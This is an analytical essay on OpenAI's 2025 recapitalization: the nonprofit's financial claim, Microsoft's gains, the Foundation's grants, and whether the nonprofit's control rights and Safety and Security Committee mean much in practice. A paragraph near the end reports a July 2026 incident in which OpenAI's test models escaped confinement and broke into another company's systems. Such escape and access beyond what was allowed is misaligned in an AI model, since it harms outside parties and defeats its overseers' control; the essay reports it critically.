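OpenAI's growth since then supports both sides. By the time of the verdict in Musk's case in May 2026, investors valued the company at $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The Foundation's stake had also grown, as Taylor had promised, and critics valued the stake at close to $200 billion that September. But if OpenAI had paid out $852 billion under Levine's caps, the nonprofit would have received $580 billion.

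### Would OpenAI have been worth less without the deal?

All of these comparisons assume that OpenAI would have been just as valuable with the caps still in place. A reader of Mowshowitz's post disputed this, arguing that investors since 2023 had put in money on the understanding that OpenAI would become a more or less normal company, and that without the change it would have been "half doomed". The nonprofit's larger claim would then have been worth less than 26 percent of a healthy company. Chan Loui had similarly told Transformer in 2024 that she thought OpenAI had taken too much outside investment to sustain its old model. She suggested that the best the nonprofit could hope for might be to "take the money and run".

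This is a serious objection, since buyers at a $500 billion valuation probably expected the conversion. But for it to succeed in the example with even odds, OpenAI's average payouts would have to fall from $500 billion to about $266 billion, where the old claim would be worth only $130 billion. The known penalties for not converting were far smaller. Investors could reclaim $6.6 billion with 9 percent interest, and SoftBank could withhold $10 billion. The greater danger was that OpenAI would fall behind competitors that could raise money more easily, and nobody has shown how much that would have cost.

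Mowshowitz dismissed the threat of refunds. People who had invested when OpenAI was worth less than $200 billion would hardly ask for their money back at $500 billion, he wrote, and if they did, OpenAI should gladly pay them. His argument is convincing only if OpenAI would still have been worth $500 billion after a failed conversion, which is the point in dispute.

He had a better answer to the argument that OpenAI needed to sell uncapped stock. He accepted that new investors might insist on no cap, but argued that this was no reason to remove existing investors' caps. OpenAI could have sold ordinary shares from then on and kept the old limits. The nonprofit would have had to share the largest profits with the new shareholders, but not with Microsoft and the other early investors, who received "hundreds of billions in value in exchange for nothing".

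"Nothing" is too strong, because OpenAI also wanted a simpler structure and needed Microsoft's consent. Mowshowitz conceded that OpenAI might have let itself end up with no choice. If so, the nonprofit bore the loss from OpenAI's weak bargaining position, and the need for new money does not explain why it had to.

### What Microsoft gained

Microsoft gave its consent as part of a wider agreement announced the same day. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Microsoft also lost any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware and gained permission to develop AGI on its own or with other partners.

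Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until 2030 or until AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI could no longer end any of Microsoft's rights just by declaring that it had built AGI, because a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. Until the panel did so, Microsoft would keep getting a share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly about 20 percent.

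Mowshowitz thought this part of the deal was a normal trade in which both companies gained. But the change to the AGI terms was a further loss for the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain noted that the old license had left open the possibility that OpenAI would not commercialize AGI at all, if that was best for humanity. Neither newsletter counted this loss when it discussed whether the nonprofit had been fairly paid.

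Mowshowitz suspected that Microsoft had taken some of the nonprofit's shares. OpenAI's announcement said that Microsoft had held 32.5 percent "excluding the impact of OpenAI's recent funding rounds". He reasoned that if this was Microsoft's share before counting the nonprofit, giving the nonprofit 26 percent should have left Microsoft with 74 percent of 32.5, or about 24 percent. Microsoft got 27 percent. He guessed that it had insisted on owning more than the nonprofit, though he said he had no inside information.

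The arithmetic is right, but the announcement says only that the 32.5 percent left out recent funding rounds, not that it left out the nonprofit. New shares equal to about 17 percent of the company would reduce 32.5 percent to 27, and two rounds account for almost exactly that much. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion in October 2024 and announced another $40 billion at $300 billion in March 2025. Ordinary dilution therefore explains the figures better than a transfer from the nonprofit does.

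Three percent of OpenAI was worth only about $15 billion, so even if Mowshowitz were right, removing the cap mattered far more. If OpenAI pays out $1 trillion, Microsoft will receive $270 billion for its 27 percent stake, about as much as Levine thought all the capped owners together could receive.

### What the Foundation has done with the money

Taylor announced that the Foundation would begin by committing $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". The health work would include data for medical research and funding for scientists. He compared AI resilience to the cybersecurity industry that developed to protect people and institutions from the dangers of the internet.

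Mowshowitz agreed that $25 billion was "real money", but only if the Foundation spent it soon. OpenAI had given no timetable. He thought curing diseases was a good cause that had little to do with making AGI go well. Altman had described resilience as covering technical safety, economic impact, cybersecurity and "much more", which Mowshowitz called "infinitely broad". He still expected, as he had in May, that the Foundation would spend much of the money on OpenAI's own services.

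In its 2024 tax filing, OpenAI reported $7.6 million in grants. In December 2025, the Foundation announced $40.5 million for 208 community nonprofits, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that this was "an embarrassingly small amount of money" given OpenAI's resources. But the Foundation had begun 2025 with about $14 million on hand, and most of its wealth was in shares of a private company, which it could not easily spend.

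The Foundation's spending grew in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it made its first full-time hires in March and pledged to grant at least $1 billion over the next year. It hired OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba to lead its work on resilience and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced funder of medical research, to lead its work on disease. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (凤凰网, 2026).

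The evidence on whether the money returns to OpenAI is mixed. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 163 nonprofits, which may spend it as they like and need not use OpenAI's products. That counts against Mowshowitz's prediction, at least for this program. Not For Private Gain (2026), however, pointed out that the Foundation had helped found RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be paying for their shares from company funds. The critics worried that the charity was covering costs the business would otherwise have paid.

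They also thought the Foundation was moving too slowly. The $1 billion it planned to spend was less than 1 percent of its assets, while the law requires private foundations to spend about 5 percent a year. The Foundation is not a private foundation and is exempt from that rule, but 5 percent of its assets at the end of 2025 would have been more than $8 billion. The slow pace is especially awkward for OpenAI because it had defended the deal by saying the nonprofit would have money before AGI arrived. In 2026 Altman said he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. By December the Foundation had approved grants equal to 4 percent of its $25 billion pledge.

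## Does the nonprofit still control OpenAI?

Mowshowitz thought the nonprofit's remaining powers could matter more than the money it had lost, if those powers lasted and the nonprofit used them wisely. Two documents from October 2025 define them: a memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, and a statement of no objection from Delaware with nearly the same conditions. Under these documents, the nonprofit can choose the company's directors and stop the release of a model it thinks is unsafe, but it cannot run the business.

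### What the agreements require

The nonprofit's control depends on Class N common stock, which only the nonprofit owns. As long as it keeps this stock, its board alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell the company or issue more Class N stock. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give the stock up.

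On most questions, the PBC's directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests, as in any PBC, but on safety and security they must consider only the mission. Suppose tests suggest that a finished model could help someone attack a power grid, and fixing the model would cost OpenAI billions of dollars in sales. An ordinary PBC's board could weigh the lost sales against the danger, but OpenAI's board is not allowed to.

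The rule is less strict about competition. Mowshowitz summarizes the terms as banning consideration of competitive pressure, but California's text doesn't mention competition. OpenAI has argued since 2018 that it must stay at the cutting edge to fulfil its mission, so a director could still oppose a delay on the grounds that a less careful company might get ahead.

The Safety and Security Committee is the main body that applies this rule. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, Altman was one of the four directors who led it, and it could only make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2024, a board resolution that OpenAI has not published gave it oversight of how the company develops and releases models. Under the agreements, it must remain a committee of the nonprofit. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC but can attend its board meetings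 and see the information its directors receive.

The committee can demand safety measures or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Mowshowitz welcomed the "explicit granting" of this power, but according to the California Attorney General's text, the committee already "has and will continue to have" it. From October 2025, OpenAI could no longer quietly take the power away, because it had promised two attorneys general to leave it in place.

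Obsolete pointed out that the attorneys general can take OpenAI to court if it breaks its promises. The nonprofit must also give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or any serious reduction in the Class N rights. California can hire experts to study the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. But the agreement gives the attorney general no veto, so California would probably have to persuade a judge to stop a change.

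### How observers judged the terms

Transformer wrote that the outcome seemed "largely consistent with the status quo", because the nonprofit still technically controlled the company. It added that the two boards were "virtually identical" and that the nonprofit's directors largely deferred to Altman.

Mowshowitz was "reasonably happy" with the control terms, which were better than he had expected. Some people had not expected the nonprofit to be able to replace directors. In May he had wanted control strong enough to guide AI development in practice, and the power to halt releases partly met that goal. He would also have liked the nonprofit to be able to hire and fire the chief executive directly.

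He doubted that the terms would last. He described the nonprofit's board as "essentially captured by Altman" and expected constant pressure on any arrangement that let a charity overrule people with far more money at stake. The nonprofit had already given up most of its financial claim, and he thought that a loss of control tends to follow.

Not For Private Gain's organizers, including Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, gave the most detailed assessment. In November 2025, they called the result a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first plan, but still contrary to the charity's mission. Their comparison of the three structures supports both judgments.

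| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What can the nonprofit control? | The management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's votes | The choice of directors, and safety and security decisions |
| What can the attorneys general oversee? | The business, through the nonprofit | The nonprofit, but not the business | The nonprofit's use of its powers, and OpenAI's compliance with the agreements |
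| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No, apart from its safety powers |

Transformer's phrase "status quo" therefore understates the legal change. Before October 2025, OpenAI had to put its mission first when it set prices, chose partners or lobbied a legislature. Now it has to do so only when a decision concerns safety or security. The phrase better describes who held power in practice, because the old board was rarely seen to overrule Altman after his return in 2023.

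Mowshowitz complained that news outlets were calling the deal a win only because they compared it with the first plan. His own praise for the control terms similarly depends on comparing them with what he and others had feared. He acknowledged this, writing that whether it "counts as a good deal" depends on the baseline.

OpenAI made the largest claim when Taylor wrote that the recapitalization "maintains the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, points out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all profess to benefit humanity, so a comparison has to look at who can enforce that aim. On paper OpenAI has a good case, because a charity appoints its whole board and can stop its products, and two states can sue if the charity neglects its duty. The closest comparison is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust,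 which elects directors there, and Mowshowitz thought it debatable how different the two arrangements are. But the charity's power to overrule the company provides little protection if the same people run both.

### Who can remove the directors, and Altman

Both newsletters misstated the nonprofit's main power, writing that it had the sole power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors. The agreements and the summary in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) use the word "sole" only for appointing them.

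Not For Private Gain, citing the PBC's certificate of incorporation, reports that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors. The other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board, or three of its nine directors, in any twelve months, and only the nonprofit can fill the empty seats.

Removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would be hard. The nonprofit holds 26 percent of the shares, so if each share carries one vote, about nine-tenths of the other shareholders' votes would have to favor removal. Microsoft, with 27 percent, could block it by voting with the nonprofit. The error therefore does not overturn either newsletter's judgment, but a director who puts the mission ahead of returns is still at risk, because the other shareholders could remove that director without any action by the nonprofit.

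Dismissing Altman also became harder. Columbia law professor David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, found that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do so. The PBC now has eight such directors, so a dismissal would take six votes and three directors could block it.

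The nonprofit could get around this by first replacing the PBC's directors, which OpenAI says it can do "at any time", but that would take two steps instead of the one it used to take. Mowshowitz did not mention the bylaw, but he had worried that a separate board between the nonprofit and the company could cause this kind of delay, which could matter a great deal in a fast-moving crisis.

### The same people on both boards

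When the deal closed, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and the business moving together. The overlap also means the nonprofit's directors know what the company is doing, which outside supervisors often do not.

The overlap between the two boards makes it hard for the nonprofit to discipline the company. A director who votes on the PBC's board to approve a risky partnership would have to decide, as a director of the nonprofit, whether that vote was a reason for dismissal. The legal conflict is smaller on safety questions, where both boards must consider only the mission. But someone has to decide which questions are about safety, and OpenAI has not said how it does this. The Midas Project, quoted by Mowshowitz, warned that OpenAI might classify pricing, partnerships and release dates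 as ordinary business.

Not For Private Gain also pointed out that if most of the nonprofit's directors are loyal mainly to the company, the special stock protects the company's leaders from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times had reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such voting rights as a defense against Musk's bid, and that companies often use them to "entrench the power of founders".

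The agreements include several measures meant to limit the conflict. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, though the PBC's chief compliance officer helps provide it. Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies. OpenAI counts every director except Altman as independent. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models.

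Two of the six had joined both boards that July: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. Both companies are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected their appointments with a possible stock market listing in 2027. The nonprofit lacked people who could judge the dangers of AI and had no role in the company, whereas Vélez and Vince are experienced business leaders. As chief executives of customers, they may still want OpenAI's products to be safe, and they won't necessarily favor the company.

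The agreements gave the nonprofit until late October 2026 to have a second director, besides Kolter, who did not sit on the PBC's board. On 9 September 2026, it appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the Safety and Security Committee, according to its announcement. Christiano had led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. He attends the PBC's board only as a non-voting observer.

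California's agreement, however, says that "at least one current NFP director" will serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to the directors of October 2025, one of them should have left the PBC's board. OpenAI's description of its structure still says a second director will "transition" in this way. Delaware's summary requires only two directors who are not on the PBC's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics in October 2026, accepted that Christiano satisfied the requirement but argued that OpenAI had met the minimum and ignored the intent.

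Their complaint is partly fair. The nonprofit now has eleven directors, so a majority is six, and at least four of those six must also sit on the PBC's board. Christiano and Kolter cannot replace anyone by themselves. But Christiano was a more independent choice than required. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He added that his joining did not endorse OpenAI's safety practices and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior they can verify.

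### Has the nonprofit used its power?

On the day of the deal, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence emerged in May 2026, when Kolter testified at the Musk trial. He said that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony.

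Directors asked for delays and got them, which is the best evidence that the committee is more than a formality. But Kolter did not disclose which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. Some of the delays may have happened before the recapitalization, since the committee already had its powers in 2024. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything that would seriously hurt the company.

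Taylor's testimony at the same trial was less reassuring. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's role. But he chairs both boards, and the agreements make the nonprofit responsible for checking the PBC's safety decisions.

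In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their confinement and broken into another company's systems. Not For Private Gain concluded that OpenAI was "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to consider only the mission on safety issues. The incident alone does not establish that, because people can make serious mistakes without putting profit first. It does show a limit to the power to halt releases, since the models did the damage before OpenAI released them. The committee also oversees development, but the public does not know whether anyone had told it about earlier warning signs. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

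Part-time directors would find it difficult to supervise that work without help. As of September 2026, there was no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff to oversee the PBC, although it had hired people to make grants. It still had no chief executive. If the committee is short of help, the nonprofit has not used its right under the agreements to get staff and technology from the PBC. The PBC must provide what the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree.

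The PBC promised an annual public report on the mission, which should have resolved much of this uncertainty. None had appeared by early September 2026, and none seems to have appeared since, although a full year had passed by 28 October. The California Attorney General's agreement requires reports "at least annually" but sets no date for the first, so OpenAI may argue that it is not late. The agreement also says little about what the reports must contain. Not For Private Gain wants the first report to explain what OpenAI counts as a safety decision, when the committee has intervened and how many people support its work. OpenAI could also answer many of these questions by publishing the 2024 resolution and its contract with the committee.

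The attorneys general know more than the public does. Senior PBC executives must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board twice a year. Whitmer and coauthors thought in 2025 that this might lead to more active supervision than under the old structure, even though the law now gave the states less to supervise. That hope is reasonable, but nothing about the meetings is public, so there is no evidence to support it.

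### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. California's agreement has no term ending the Class N rights when that happens. OpenAI could sell ordinary shares to the public while the nonprofit kept its Class N stock and continued to appoint every director. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it will use this structure and that the Safety and Security Committee will keep its contractual rights.

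A stock market listing would weaken the nonprofit's position somewhat even if OpenAI did not change the Class N stock. The nonprofit's ordinary votes help it protect directors from removal, and issuing new shares would reduce its percentage of those votes. If its stake fell to 20 percent, other shareholders would need about 83 percent of their own votes to remove a director, compared with 90 percent when the deal closed. They still could not choose the replacement.

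The greater risk is that new investors might want the nonprofit to give up some of its special rights, and that its directors might agree. Mowshowitz raised this risk in October 2025, when he asked about the clause that lets the nonprofit's board give up the Class N stock: "What happens if Altman wants that?" The directors would have to be able to defend the decision as good for the mission. It would presumably count as a change of control, so California would get at least 21 days' notice, after which only a lawsuit could stop the directors.
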